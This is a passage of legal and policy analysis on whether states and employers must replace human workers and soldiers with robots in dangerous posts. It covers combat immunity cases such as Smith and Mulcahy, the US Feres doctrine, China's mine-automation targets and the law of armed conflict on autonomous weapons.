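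In American law the regulator must prove that a safety measure was feasible, whereas in British law the employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable. The general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. In *National Realty* (1973), which concerned a foreman who died while riding on the running board of a loader, the federal appeals court in Washington held that the government must specify what the employer should have done and show that it was feasible and likely to help, but need not show that the rest of the industry already did it. Expense alone does not make a measure infeasible, though a threat to the employer's survival might. The difference in the burden of proof could decide a case about a new kind of robot that has been through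 only a few trials.

In *SeaWorld v Perez* (2014), the same court considered whether a job needs to put a person in danger at all. A killer whale had killed a trainer during a show in 2010, and the regulator wanted barriers or a minimum distance between trainers and whales. SeaWorld argued that close contact was essential to its shows. It lost by two votes to one, partly because it had already kept trainers further away from that whale, which showed that it could. In July 2025 the regulator proposed to stop applying the clause to hazards inseparable from certain professional activities, such as live performance. Supply driving would fit this exception poorly, since the platoon gains nothing from the danger to the driver.

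### China's targets for mines

China has set targets for removing people from dangerous mining posts. In the National Mine Safety Administration's *关于深入推进矿山智能化建设促进矿山安全发展的指导意见* (2024), a set of guiding opinions on automating mines, seven government agencies called for robots or other intelligent equipment to take over at least 30 per cent of dangerous and heavy posts in coal mines and 20 per cent in other mines by 2026. They also wanted at least 10 per cent fewer people underground. They encouraged companies to write a replacement plan for each trade and post and to replace workers wherever possible, but told officials not to impose one solution on every mine. The closest provision to a firm rule is that new coal mines with the worst gas, rock-burst or water hazards should in principle include automated cutting and tunnelling from the design stage.

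China Energy News (2026) reports that China had 1,066 intelligent coal mines at the end of 2025, with more than 65 per cent of the country's coal capacity, already above the programme's 60 per cent target for 2026. Xinhua's *Smart technologies power high-quality development of China's mining industry* (2026) counts more than 4,000 autonomous trucks in operation. Neither report gives the share of dangerous posts that machines have taken over, and no agency appears to have published it. The evidence is mostly from individual mines. At Xiaobaodang in Shaanxi, robots now inspect an underground substation and pump room that used to need two people on every shift. At nearby Caojiatan, three to five people on the surface watch a ten-kilometre conveyor that 20 or 30 used to patrol.

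A proposed revision of China's mining safety law would do little to turn the targets into duties. According to NPC Observer's *Mine Safety Law of the People's Republic of China*, public consultation on the revision ran from 21 May to 20 June 2026, and the legislature has not yet adopted it. The draft, *中华人民共和国矿山安全法（修订草案征求意见稿）* (2026), requires companies to promote automation but only encourages them to use it to reduce the number of workers. It sets fines for failing to connect a mine's safety data to the government's system, but not for leaving a person in a post that a robot could fill. For confined spaces it requires a supervisor, a risk assessment and internal approval but, unlike Britain's stricter 1997 regulations, does not require the company to look first for a way to avoid entry.

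In August 2026 China's government published its coal plan for 2026 to 2030, *煤炭工业发展“十五五”规划* (2026). The plan calls for robots in dangerous posts and for automation at mines with severe hazards or a record of serious accidents. It raises the target for intelligent capacity to 75 per cent by 2030 but sets no figure for replacing people in dangerous posts.

Chinese engineers are cautious about how soon robots can fully replace miners. *Overview of development and research on intelligent mining robots in China* concludes that mining robots will remain at a development stage for a considerable time. *Common difficulties and technology upgrade path of coal mine intelligent construction* describes an "intermediate bottleneck", in which companies invest heavily but see little direct return. Targets can also encourage companies to build projects just to impress inspectors, which a draft notice from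 the Xinjiang Emergency Management Department, *关于进一步加强煤矿智能化建设和推进智能化煤矿常态化运行的通知*, warns them not to do.

Some operators deceive inspectors. After an explosion in Shanxi killed more than 80 miners in May 2026, Mysteel reported that inspectors had found the operators concealed a working face and falsified the register of people underground. A target for replacing workers means little if operators hide workers from inspectors.

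### When the employer is the Crown

The 1974 Act binds the Crown, so the Ministry of Defence owes soldiers cleaning a fuel tank at a base in Britain the same general duty as any other employer. But section 48 exempts the Crown from prosecution and enforceable notices, although individual officers can still face charges. Against the ministry itself, HSE can only issue a Crown censure, which is embarrassing but carries no fine. The censure formally records that there was enough evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction. HSE censured the ministry in 2016 over the deaths of three reservists after a special forces selection march in the Brecon Beacons in hot weather in July 2013.

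The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 partly lifted government departments' immunity by allowing them to be prosecuted for deaths caused by gross management failures. But the offence does not cover operations in which troops face attack, preparation and direct support for those operations, or hazardous training needed to keep the forces effective. It therefore clearly excludes supply missions under drone attack.

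The Defence Secretary can also exempt the forces from the Work at Height Regulations and much of the 1999 Management Regulations by issuing a written certificate in the interests of national security. Even without a certificate, the 1974 Act does not protect the supply driver on an overseas operation, because it does not generally apply outside Great Britain.

The ministry fills part of this gap with its own policy. Where the department is exempt from the law, the Defence Secretary's policy statement on health and safety commits it to arrangements at least as good as the law requires, so far as reasonably practicable. The statement applies British standards overseas on the same condition. A planner sending supplies down a road abroad should therefore make roughly the calculation in *Edwards*, though policy rather than law requires it. A driver's family might use this policy as Mrs Long used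 the order to carry satellite phones, although the policy is much vaguer and the ministry can rewrite it.

### Soldiers under European, American and Australian safety law

Article 2 of the EU directive exempts the armed forces, the police and civil protection only where features peculiar to those services "inevitably conflict with it". Even then, the state must protect workers' safety as far as possible. The Court of Justice also read the military exception narrowly in a 2021 case about a Slovenian soldier's working hours. It held that the working time rules do not apply to operations or operational training, but can apply to ordinary guard duty. By analogy, the directive fully protects a soldier cleaning a tank in barracks, while the state owes a driver under fire only the duty to protect safety as far as possible.

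In the United States, Executive Order 12196 of 1980 extends workplace safety protection to federal employees but excludes military personnel and uniquely military equipment and operations.

Australia's Work Health and Safety Act 2011, by contrast, binds the federal government, covers members of the defence force and allows prosecution of the Commonwealth. In 2025 a court in Sydney fined the Department of Defence A$188,000 after the department admitted failing to manage the risks to an air force technician who had taken his own life. The Act also makes gross disproportion part of the statutory test. An employer must first consider the likelihood and severity of harm, what it knew or should have known, and whether suitable ways of removing the risk were available. Only then may it consider the cost, including whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

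The Act suits a claim about robots in the Australian army well, but under section 12D it does not require action that could reasonably be expected to prejudice Australia's defence. The Chief of the Defence Force can also declare, with the minister's approval, that parts of the Act do not apply to particular activities. Regulators can therefore enforce the duty in training and on bases, but probably not on a supply run in wartime. Australia's example still weakens the claim that an army cannot function if a regulator can take it to court.

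### Remote first in bomb disposal

The clearest preference for using machines instead of the state's own personnel is in professional standards. International Mine Action Standard 09.31, which the United Nations Mine Action Service maintains, covers the disposal of improvised explosive devices. Its first choice is remote methods, in which the operator works from a safe distance, typically through a robot. Its second is semi-remote methods, in which the operator approaches briefly to place a tool or attach a line and then withdraws. Manual work on the device is the last resort. The police department in Jenkins's example would thus also be departing from accepted practice.

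Military doctrine specifies when urgency overrides the preference for removing people from danger. NATO armies sort bomb-disposal incidents into categories. In category A, which covers grave and immediate threats such as a bomb strapped to a hostage, the team must start at once, whatever the risk to the operator. In lower categories, the team can wait for a robot to arrive or for a failed one to be replaced. A similar rule for supply could require uncrewed runs for routine loads but allow a crewed run when a platoon is about to run out of ammunition.

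The mine-action standards are not law by themselves. National authorities adopt them, sometimes with changes, and funders of clearance often write them into contracts. An English judge could treat an unexplained departure from them as evidence of carelessness, but could not simply extend them to other work. Bomb-disposal teams also had remotely operated vehicles for decades before this standard appeared; the British Army first used its Wheelbarrow robot in Northern Ireland in 1972. No comparable standard appears to exist for front-line supply, so a driver's family would have to persuade a judge to set one.

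## The case against a duty

Opponents of a duty think judges should not set rules for fighting a war, and that a judge who decided when an army must stop sending drivers to the front would be doing so. Their argument holds even if the machines work very well. They can concede that a robot would have saved the driver and that the ministry was slow to buy one, and still think ministers should answer to Parliament for such failures. In their view, lawsuits would do more harm than the failures themselves, because commanders and officials would make decisions with a future trial in mind.

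### Two darkened ships

Combat immunity began with a claim by a shipping company. Shortly after one in the morning on 3 September 1940, the Australian cruiser *Adelaide* collided with the merchant ship *Coptic* off New South Wales. Both were sailing without lights, on exactly opposite courses. The owners alleged that the cruiser was going too fast with a poor lookout, and that the navy, which had given the *Coptic* its route, should have told the cruiser's captain where the *Coptic* would be. The government replied that the *Adelaide* had been on active operations against the enemy.

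In the High Court of Australia's *Shaw Savill and Albion Company Limited v The Commonwealth* (1940), all five judges accepted that the government would have a good defence if it could prove that its forces were operating against the enemy. Four of them held that such forces owe private individuals no duty of care. Mr Justice Dixon explained that otherwise men would go into action "accompanied by the law of civil negligence". He also rejected keeping the duty but expecting less care in battle, because a court would still have to decide whether a sailor in a fight might have been more careful. The fifth, Mr Justice Starke, accepted the defence because he thought the conduct of war was not a matter for courts, at least while the war lasted.

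Dixon's rule covered attack, retreat, pursuit and avoidance, but a warship on patrol, or even in a convoy, still had to take care around other shipping. A supply run looks more like a convoy than an attack, which helps the driver's family. The ministry would answer that drones hunt the pickup all the way to the front, so the whole drive counts as avoidance.

The judges also refused to take an admiral's word that the *Adelaide* had been on active operations. This case, the leading one on combat immunity, went to trial, and the government lost and had to pay the claimant because the captain had navigated carelessly.

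### When soldiers sued

In *Groves v Commonwealth* (1982), the Australian High Court let an airman sue over a peacetime injury. Chief Justice Gibbs remarked that it was "common sense and sound policy" to have no liability for negligence during an actual engagement. The court did not need to decide that point because there had been no engagement, and Gibbs gave little further reasoning.

In *Mulcahy v Ministry of Defence* (1996), the English Court of Appeal ruled that a soldier was not owed a duty of care in battle. According to The Independent's *No duty of care owed to soldier in wartime* (1996), Richard Mulcahy was on a team firing a howitzer from Saudi Arabia into Iraq during the 1991 Gulf War. His sergeant sent him to the front of the gun for water and then fired it, and the blast damaged his hearing. The ministry conceded that the injury was foreseeable and the relationship close enough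 for a duty. Lord Justice Neill nevertheless held that it would not be fair, just and reasonable to make one soldier owe another a duty of care while engaging the enemy. He added that the ministry had no duty to maintain a safe system of work in battle conditions.

Mulcahy's barrister had argued that these were not battle conditions. The Independent reported him as saying that a BBC crew was filming the gun team at the time and that there was "no danger at all". Mulcahy lost, so the immunity can apply to an operation even when the claimant is in no danger from the enemy. *Mulcahy* is a serious obstacle to the driver's family, because a claim that robots should have replaced drivers is largely about the system of work.

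Mr Justice Owen took the immunity furthest in *Multiple Claimants v Ministry of Defence* (2003). About 2,000 former service personnel said that the ministry had failed to prevent or treat psychiatric injuries from combat between 1969 and 1996, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *No duty of care in combat*. In their pleadings, which BAILII reproduces, the claimants accepted that a soldier's welfare comes second to the fighting once a battle begins. Owen reasoned that the same must be true when officers plan and prepare for a particular battle, including when they decide where to send medical staff. He also extended the immunity to peacekeeping and policing under threat of attack.

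A year later, in *Bici v Ministry of Defence* (2004), Mr Justice Elias took the opposite view. British peacekeepers in Kosovo had shot two civilians dead. Elias treated combat immunity as an exception to a constitutional principle from 1765, that the government cannot excuse a wrong by pleading the interests of the state, so he read the immunity narrowly. He thought the law should always expect some care from soldiers, and that the difficulty of their task should affect only how much. Dixon had rejected that approach for battle, but Elias was dealing with a peacekeeping patrol. The majority in *Smith* agreed with Elias.

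### The dissents in *Smith*

Lord Mance, who wrote the main dissent from the UK Supreme Court's judgment, thought that neither Article 2 nor negligence law let soldiers' families sue over deaths in combat. Lord Wilson agreed with him.

His first objection was that a court cannot try a claim about equipment without also judging how the battle was fought. The tank claimants blamed only missing technology, yet they alleged in their own pleadings that a Major McDuff had learned, some 12 hours before the shooting, where the friendly tanks were and had told nobody. The ministry could argue that the major was the real cause. In a claim about robots, it could similarly argue that the fleet was adequate and that a lieutenant chose the pickup. The judge would then have to decide whether the lieutenant was careless, which is what the immunity is supposed to prevent. Lord Hope, for the majority, agreed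 that the two kinds of allegation are hard to separate, but concluded that a judge should hear the evidence before ruling on either.

Lord Mance took his examples of hindsight from military history. He asked whether the heliograph, a signalling mirror, would have saved the British force that the Zulus destroyed at Isandlwana in 1879. The Australian engineer Lancelot de Mole offered the War Office a tank design in 1912, 1914 and 1916, and after the war a commission called it brilliant but ahead of its time. Someone whose relative died before the army had tanks could have made roughly the argument that the supply driver's family makes about robots.

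The majority answered that courts should look closely at when each decision was made and what pressures the decision-maker was under. Ordinary negligence law also forbids hindsight, which helped the employers in *Baker v Quantum Clothing*. Lord Mance thought that telling judges to be cautious acknowledged the problem without solving it. His criticism has some force, since a claimant can always choose which forgotten trial report to show a judge.

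Lord Mance's best legal point was that courts had refused to impose a duty even on officials who had time to think, which the majority treated as a reason for imposing one. In *Hill v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (1989), the House of Lords held that the police owed no duty of care to the last victim of a serial killer they had failed to catch. In *Van Colle* (2008), it reached the same result where police had ignored a man's reports of specific threats. The officers in both cases had weeks or longer to think. The judges ruled out a duty because they feared it would lead the police to investigate defensively and waste effort on old cases. Lord Mance argued that if this reasoning protects detectives, it should also protect the people who equip armies.

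Lord Hope replied that military operations vary too much for one rule to cover them all. A stronger reply became available in 2018, when the UK Supreme Court held in *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* that the police have no general immunity, and that judges should ask what is fair, just and reasonable only in new kinds of case. An employer's duty to its staff is established, but a ministry would say that a duty to equip them for combat is new.

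Lord Mance also objected to where the majority's approach would place the blame. A soldier under fire and a minister setting the budget would usually escape liability, while a middle-ranking officer who allocates vehicles would face ordinary standards of fault. The majority never really answered this objection. In the robot cases, the officer running the depot would be the person in the chain most exposed to liability, perhaps because of a shortage of trainers that someone else caused.

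On Article 2, he thought British judges should not review armies' procurement and training until Strasbourg had clearly decided to do so. He accepted that the ministry can still be liable if equipment has a defect that could just as easily have hurt someone on Salisbury Plain, an army training area in England. On this view, a driver crushed by a faulty robot in training could sue, but the family of a driver who died for lack of a robot could not.

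Lord Carnwath agreed with Lord Mance about the tank claims and largely about Article 2. He described the claimants as caught in a dilemma, with no middle ground in war. The closer their complaint comes to the fighting, the more likely combat immunity is to defeat it, but the further back they go, the more they are challenging policy and spending, which courts also leave alone.

*Rigby v Chief Constable of Northamptonshire* (1985) is a close analogy for a decision not to buy robots. Police set fire to a building by firing a gas canister into it. The judge held them liable for firing it without fire-fighting equipment to hand, but not for having failed to buy a different gas device with a lower fire risk. On that reasoning, a soldier's family could not sue the army for failing to buy robots, but might be able to sue it for carelessly using the equipment it had. In war, though, combat immunity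 would often defeat the second claim as well.

Lord Carnwath disagreed with Lord Mance about the Snatch Land Rover claims. Lord Mance noted that nobody in the lower courts had denied that the patrols were active operations, and he would not let anyone dispute it so late. Lord Carnwath thought the claimants could still argue that an occupation was different from war, though he expected most claims from peacekeeping to fail anyway.

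### The critics outside court

Jonathan Morgan, a Cambridge legal academic whose work Lord Carnwath cited, wrote *Clearing the Fog of Law* (2015) with Richard Ekins and Tom Tugendhat for Policy Exchange, a British think tank. The paper argues that the majority's line between preparation and combat depends mostly on how a lawyer words the claim, since almost any combat injury can be blamed on training or equipment. A driver's death in a drone strike can also be blamed on a commander's order or on a failure to buy robots, and the family will naturally plead the failure to buy robots.

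*The Fog of Law* (Tugendhat and Croft, 2013), an earlier Policy Exchange report, argues that litigation harms the army even if most claimants lose, because it makes officers cautious in the way that malpractice suits make doctors cautious. It adds that a commander cannot make the troops' safety the first priority, because then no operation would ever begin. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *UK Armed Forces* (2014) similarly concluded that fear of long legal reviews of legitimate combat decisions was harming military leadership.

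The evidence for this comes mostly from officers, many of whom spoke to the critics anonymously. The earlier report counted 5,827 claims against the ministry in 2012/13, according to the Law Gazette, but only 205 claimants succeeded, with an average payment of £70,000. That comes to about £14 million for claims of every kind, not just those about combat. *The judicialisation of war?* (Scorer 2013) reported that some critics also feared soldiers would obtain injunctions to stop operations until the ministry proved that it had equipped them properly. No British soldier appears to have obtained one since.

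It is also unclear how fear of a lawsuit would affect a commander who has robots. The commander would probably use them, which is what the family wants. The critics' concern makes more sense if the commander delays an attack until robots arrive, or leaves a platoon short of ammunition because nobody will sign the order for a crewed resupply run.

*Barking up the Wrong Tree* (Sari and Quénivet, 2015) argues against Policy Exchange's account of judges defeating the army. The solicitors who acted for the Snatch families objected, in Hodge Jones & Allen's *Clearing the fog of law a response*, that Policy Exchange's treatment of human rights law was misleading, though they have an interest in claims like the families'. Even Lord Justice Moses, who had heard *Smith* in the Court of Appeal and wrote the foreword to *The Fog of Law*, had doubts. He wrote that an immunity is useful only if both sides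 can see at once where it applies, and that combat immunity could never be that clear because nobody can say exactly when combat begins.

### Why robots make the judge's task harder

Suppose the army in the earlier example has £5.1 million a year to spend on protecting its people and three ways to spend it. The robots' cost and effect come from the supply road example, and the other figures are again invented.

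| Purchase | Cost a year | Lives saved a year | Cost per life saved | Value at £2m a life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jammers against drones | £3.0m | 4 | £0.75m | £8m |
| Forward surgical team | £2.0m | 2 | £1.0m | £4m |
| Cargo robots on one road | £2.1m | 1.5 | £1.4m | £3m |

The jammers, the surgical team and the robots are all worth buying under the Hand formula, which compares the burden of a precaution with the loss it prevents. The army can afford only two, and the jammers and the surgical team together save the most lives, six. The driver's family can still prove that the robots were worth more than they cost. If fear of that claim leads the ministry to buy the robots instead of the surgical team, it saves 5.5 lives instead of six. The judge hears from the driver's widow but not from the wounded soldiers the surgeons would have saved.

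A ministry that had made this comparison could submit it as evidence, and under the majority's guidance it would almost certainly win. The argument is therefore strong against a duty to buy robots but much weaker against a duty to consider them. Opponents would answer that defence budgets contain hundreds of programmes, many of them meant to deter attacks, so the lives they save cannot be counted. A court that required a table like this one for every purchase would be demanding false precision.

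Secrecy makes the comparison harder to use. To justify keeping drivers on a road, the ministry might have to reveal that enemy jamming stopped six robots in ten there, which would help the enemy. Dixon foresaw this difficulty in *Shaw Savill* and suggested hearing evidence in private, postponing the trial or deciding the case on the burden of proof. Since the Justice and Security Act 2013, English judges have been able to protect secret evidence in civil cases by considering it without showing it to the claimant, but the family may then lose without learning why.

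Buying early can also waste money, because each side in a war adapts to the other's machines. The army on the supply road loses 50 robots a year. If it buys three years' supply at once, it pays £4.5 million for 150. In the first year the robots bring a net gain of £900,000. If the enemy then learns to defeat that model, the remaining 100 are worthless and the army loses the £3 million it paid for them, leaving it £2.1 million worse off overall. Buying 50 at a time avoids most of this risk, though a manufacturer may not keep a production line open for such small orders. The risk of waste should therefore affect how many robots the army buys and on what contract, but it is little reason to buy none.

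Courts are also slow. The Supreme Court did not let the claims over deaths between 2003 and 2006 go to trial until 2013. On that timetable, a court hearing a claim about robots would be judging machines that the army had already replaced several times.

### What Parliament has done

Parliament allowed the Defence Secretary to block negligence claims over warlike operations abroad by making an order that revives the pre-1987 bar on suits by service personnel. When the government supported repealing the bar, it explained that soldiers' no-fault benefits had once roughly matched court damages, but that by 1986 damages could be considerably higher. A junior minister told MPs that nobody in the debate had opposed using the power in wartime.

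Lord Justice Moses suspected that ministers had left the power unused because no politician wanted to take away soldiers' right to sue. Policy Exchange urged the government in a 2015 report to revive the bar at once, according to Lawfare. An order reviving it would probably end the negligence claim by the driver's family, but not a claim under the Human Rights Act.

In late 2016 the government proposed a different solution: writing combat immunity into statute and extending it from combat to all military operations, while paying injured personnel and bereaved families through a linked compensation scheme. Streetguide's *Parliamentary Debate* records the Defence Secretary's reasons: claimants faced long and frustrating cases, legal costs often far exceeded the damages, and judges had to second-guess military decisions. The scheme was meant to pay what a court would have awarded for negligence,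 without requiring claimants to prove negligence. It would have given the driver's family the money it wants but not the ruling. Parliament has not enacted the proposal, and combat immunity remains a common law rule.

The government also pledged in 2016 to suspend parts of the European Convention during future conflicts. RUSI's *Military Action Under Lawfare* notes that the government has not done so in any conflict since, and that Article 2 would largely still apply if it did.

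The Overseas Operations (Service Personnel and Veterans) Act 2021 set time limits on claims arising from overseas operations in which troops face attack. According to the government's explanation, published by UK Parliament, ministers wanted to reduce what commanders called the "chilling effect" of possible proceedings many years later. Judges generally can no longer allow a negligence claim for injury or death after six years. A human rights claim must start within six years of the act complained of, or within 12 months of the claimant learning of it if that is later.

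The time limits apply to soldiers and their families as well as to foreign civilians. The minister, Johnny Mercer, says in Parallel Parliament's *Overseas Operations (Service Personnel and Veterans) Bill (Fourth sitting)* (2020) that European human rights law would not allow a limit for one group and not the other. The Snatch families would have met the deadline, since they issued their claims within about three years of the deaths. A claim over robots might be harder to bring in time. If the claim is about a decision not to buy them, and the driver dies seven years after that decision, the family may have only the 12-month alternative.

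An opposition amendment to the same bill would have created a duty of care towards personnel, but only for legal, pastoral and mental health support during investigations and litigation. Parallel Parliament's *Overseas Operations (Service Personnel and Veterans) Bill (Tenth sitting) Debate* (2020) shows that the amendment expressly left combat immunity unchanged. The amendment did not become law.

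The Armed Forces Bill of 2026 was at its report stage in the House of Lords on 21 October. According to Forces News' *Armed Forces Bill*, its main reforms concern housing, protection for victims of sexual assault and domestic abuse, and the reserves. The Lords defeated the government by 259 votes to 173 over the standard of single soldiers' accommodation. None of these reforms affects claims about equipment in combat.

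*Warfare Not Lawfare* (2026), from the Prosperity Institute think tank, makes a much broader proposal, a Military Operations Bill under which courts would judge operations by the law of armed conflict. That law mainly protects civilians, prisoners and the wounded, and contains very little on what a state owes its own fit soldiers. If the bill replaced human rights and negligence claims with that law, the driver's family would have almost nothing to rely on.

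### The American bar

In *Feres v United States* (1950), the US Supreme Court considered claims over a soldier's death in a barracks fire and alleged negligence by army surgeons who treated two others. Congress had allowed people to sue the federal government for negligence in 1946, but the court held that service members could not sue for injuries "incident to service". It reasoned that no private employer commands an army, so private law had no comparable liability to apply, and that soldiers already received statutory compensation. Later judges put more weight on discipline, because a lawsuit would require a civilian court to second-guess military orders. Lord Carnwath observed in *Smith* that American courts apply the rule to many situations with no direct link to combat.

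Even without *Feres*, an American driver's family would face two exceptions in the 1946 Act. One bars claims arising from combatant activities in time of war. The other, the discretionary function exception, protects government choices based on policy. In *Berkovitz v United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that this exception applies only if the official had a choice and it was the kind of choice that involves weighing policy. If a regulation required uncrewed vehicles on a certain road, the commander would have no choice and the exception would not apply. A decision about which vehicles to buy would almost always fall within it.

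Justice Antonin Scalia argued in a 1987 dissent that the court had decided *Feres* wrongly. Justice Clarence Thomas has repeatedly urged his colleagues to reconsider it, including in 2025 and in 2019, when they declined to hear the case of a Navy nurse who had died after giving birth in a military hospital. Also in 2019, Congress let service members claim compensation for military medical malpractice, but from the Defense Department rather than in court. Other claimants still worry about the doctrine. *Soldiers' attempt to sue Army for negligence may end before it begins* (Perez, 2023) reports on two soldiers who accused the army of negligence after an army doctor allegedly sexually abused them.

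These campaigns mostly concern hospitals, accidents and abuse. Even if they succeeded, the family of a driver killed in combat would still have to overcome the other two exceptions.

### What the family has without a claim

The driver's family would still have the no-fault payments of the Armed Forces Compensation Scheme, though court damages can be larger. The payments follow a tariff, and the family can challenge them before a specialised tribunal. Lord Mance saw the scheme as part of the background to his refusal of a claim. The payments do not depend on whether a robot was available, so they put no particular pressure on the ministry to find out.

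When the army brings a soldier's body home to England or Wales, a coroner normally investigates how the soldier died, and can examine equipment and planning where the state may have failed to protect life. Coroners cannot decide civil liability, but if they think action is needed to prevent similar deaths, they must write to anyone with the power to take it, and the recipient has 56 days to reply. A coroner who learned of forty robots in a depot could therefore require the Defence Secretary to explain what the army would do about them, but could not order the army to use them.

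Some opponents of lawsuits also object to inquests. Field Marshal Lord Guthrie, a former head of the armed forces, complained to a parliamentary committee that a coroner had blamed a company commander for a split-second decision made without complete intelligence.

Lord Rodger had asked in an earlier case why lawyers complaining about armour never mentioned Parliament, where ministers have to answer for such choices. The history of the Snatch partly supports his point. In July 2006, amid growing criticism in Parliament and the press, the Defence Secretary, Des Browne, announced the purchase of about 100 heavily protected vehicles, later called Mastiffs. That was 11 years before the ministry settled with Susan Smith, but a year after her son's death, and soldiers went on dying in Snatches while the army waited for enough of the new vehicles.

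## Limits set by the protection of civilians and by weapons law

The supply driver's family wants an unarmed robot. Suppose instead that an infantry soldier dies clearing a farmhouse, and the soldier's family argues that the army should have sent in an armed robot first. If civilians were sheltering there, the robot might have killed them, even though it would have saved the soldier.

A British court is unlikely to hold that the ministry should have broken the law of armed conflict to protect a soldier. The question is harder when the law allows the ministry to use a robot that would endanger civilians more than soldiers on foot would.

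### Ten farmhouses

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds Britain, Ukraine and Russia but not the United States. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians. Its rule of proportionality also forbids any attack that the attacker should expect to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

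Article 57 also requires those who plan an attack to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics to avoid, or at least minimise, harm to civilians, even when the expected harm is not excessive. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it said it understood "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The safety of the attacking soldiers is a military consideration, so it counts, but neither the Protocol nor Britain's statement specifies how much weight it carries.

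Suppose an army has to take ten similar farmhouses, and its planners expect the following deaths (the figures are invented). Remotely operated robots sometimes lose their link to the operator, and soldiers then have to finish taking the farmhouse. Autonomous robots need no link but mistake more civilians for fighters.

| Method | Soldiers killed | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|
| Infantry | 20 | 10 |
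| Remotely operated armed robots | 5 | 10 |
| Autonomous armed robots | 0 | 20 |

Remotely operated robots would save 15 soldiers with no additional civilian deaths, so a claim for them by the soldier's family would not conflict with the law of armed conflict, though it would still face the objections about combat immunity and defence spending. Autonomous robots would save five more soldiers, but ten more civilians would die. An army that has both kinds would find it hard to explain under Article 57 why using the remotely operated ones was not feasible.

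The choice is much harder if the army has only infantry and autonomous robots. The robots reduce total deaths from 30 to 20 but double the civilian deaths. The proportionality rule may not settle the matter, because it compares civilian deaths with the military value of each farmhouse, and two civilian deaths might not be excessive for one farmhouse. The answer under Article 57 depends on whether it is feasible to send infantry when two of them will probably die each time, and a military lawyer could argue either way. If a court found a duty to the soldiers here, it would require a choice that the law only permits, and more civilians would die.

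### How much danger soldiers must accept

NATO made a choice of this kind when it bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999. Its pilots mostly flew above 15,000 feet, out of reach of many air defences, and NATO lost nobody to enemy fire. Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilian deaths. In April, NATO aircraft bombed a convoy near Djakovica that the pilots had taken for a military one, and killed some 70 refugees. A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal concluded in 2000 that flying above the reach of air defences was not unlawful in itself. It thought that a closer look might have helped the pilots at Djakovica but recommended no investigation. So the law tolerates some transfer of risk from pilots to civilians, but the committee did not suggest that NATO had been obliged to keep its pilots that high.

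In 2005, the Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin argued that a state fighting terrorists should rank its soldiers' safety above that of some civilians. In their ordering, a state must try hardest to avoid harm to its own civilians, then to other civilians in territory it effectively controls, then to its soldiers, and then to uninvolved people in places it does not control. They reason that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, often a conscript, for whom the state has a special responsibility.

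The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer rejected this in 2009. They imagined that the militant group Hezbollah had seized a kibbutz in northern Israel and was holding civilians there, who might be Israelis, foreign volunteers or Lebanese villagers. Margalit and Walzer held that the Israeli army should fight with the same care in every case, and that soldiers show they mean to spare civilians by accepting some risk themselves. Walzer agrees, according to Gross (2016) in *The New Way of War*, that fighters who hide behind civilians bear responsibility for the deaths, but he does not think this relieves the attacking army of its own.

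A legal duty to deploy armed machines would give Kasher and Yadlin's ranking some legal force, at least for civilians abroad. The soldier's family can appeal to the same special relationship between a state and the people it sends to fight. That relationship justifies spending more money on soldiers, and probably accepting a slower advance, but it is a weaker reason for killing more villagers, who have no part in it. Margalit and Walzer show that soldiers must take some extra risk, but they give no figure, which leaves open whether 20 soldiers should die to spare ten civilians.

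In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) defend "killer robots" mainly by asking whether the machines redistribute risk fairly, rather than by adding up the lives saved. They borrow from engineering the idea of a tolerance level, the degree of reliability that a system must reach. For a bridge, this level depends on what the bridge is worth, what it costs, the damage a collapse would do, and who would suffer. It matters who would suffer because the people at risk do not always benefit from the bridge. A society that allowed nobody to impose any risk on anyone would be paralysed, so some impositions must be fair.

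Simpson and Müller also explain why one accident may prove little. If a malaria drug may acceptably cause hallucinations in one patient in 1,000, a single hallucinating patient does not show that the drug is too dangerous. Only figures from many patients can show that. They conclude that public authorities must test and license such technologies, and that some killer robots will meet the standard of fairness.

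This approach favours using the remotely operated robots at the farmhouses, because they leave civilians no worse off than infantry would. The autonomous robots are harder to justify, because the people inside the farmhouses bear all of the extra risk, did not agree to it and may gain nothing from it. That might change if the army were freeing those people from an occupier, since they would then share in the benefit. Fairness therefore depends partly on the purpose of the war, which courts have been able to leave aside when hearing soldiers' claims under Article 2.

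Article 2 protects civilians as well as soldiers. In *Isayeva v. Russia* (2005), the Strasbourg court found that Russia had breached it by dropping heavy bombs on a Chechen village full of civilians. If a soldier's family relies on Article 2 to demand an armed machine, the people in the farmhouse may be able to rely on it too, provided they come within the state's jurisdiction. Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk has the same limit, since it requires the safer means to respect the demands of justice. English negligence law would probably reach a similar result, because a judge deciding which precautions were reasonable would count the danger they created for bystanders.

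### When civilians are safer with the machine

Using autonomous systems to protect soldiers does not always shift risk to civilians. Some lawyers argue that the law of armed conflict may come to require such systems in order to protect civilians.

Gross, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, asks whether a commander planning an attack in a crowded city must use armed drones if they are available and more precise than the alternatives. He finds no treaty that requires it and no rule of customary law, which would need consistent practice by states and a belief among them that the law obliges it. Earlier writers had mostly reached the same conclusion about guided bombs, which were far more accurate than their predecessors. Gross extends the argument beyond drones in a shorter piece for Just Security, *Is There an International Duty to Use More Accurate Weapons?*, which notes that half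 the bombs from a fighter-bomber in 1944 could be expected to land more than 300 metres from the target. For precision weapons in the 1990s, the figure was about three metres.

Gross nevertheless derives a duty from Article 57. He argues that if an army owns a weapon that would do the job and kill fewer civilians, using it is a feasible precaution. Feasibility depends on what a state has, so a rich army with many drones owes more than a poor army without them. Gross adapts this idea from the legal scholar Gabriella Blum, who compares it to environmental treaties that require more of richer countries. He thinks states would never agree to a treaty with different rules for rich and poor armies, but that judges and military lawyers could reach a similar result by interpreting "feasible".

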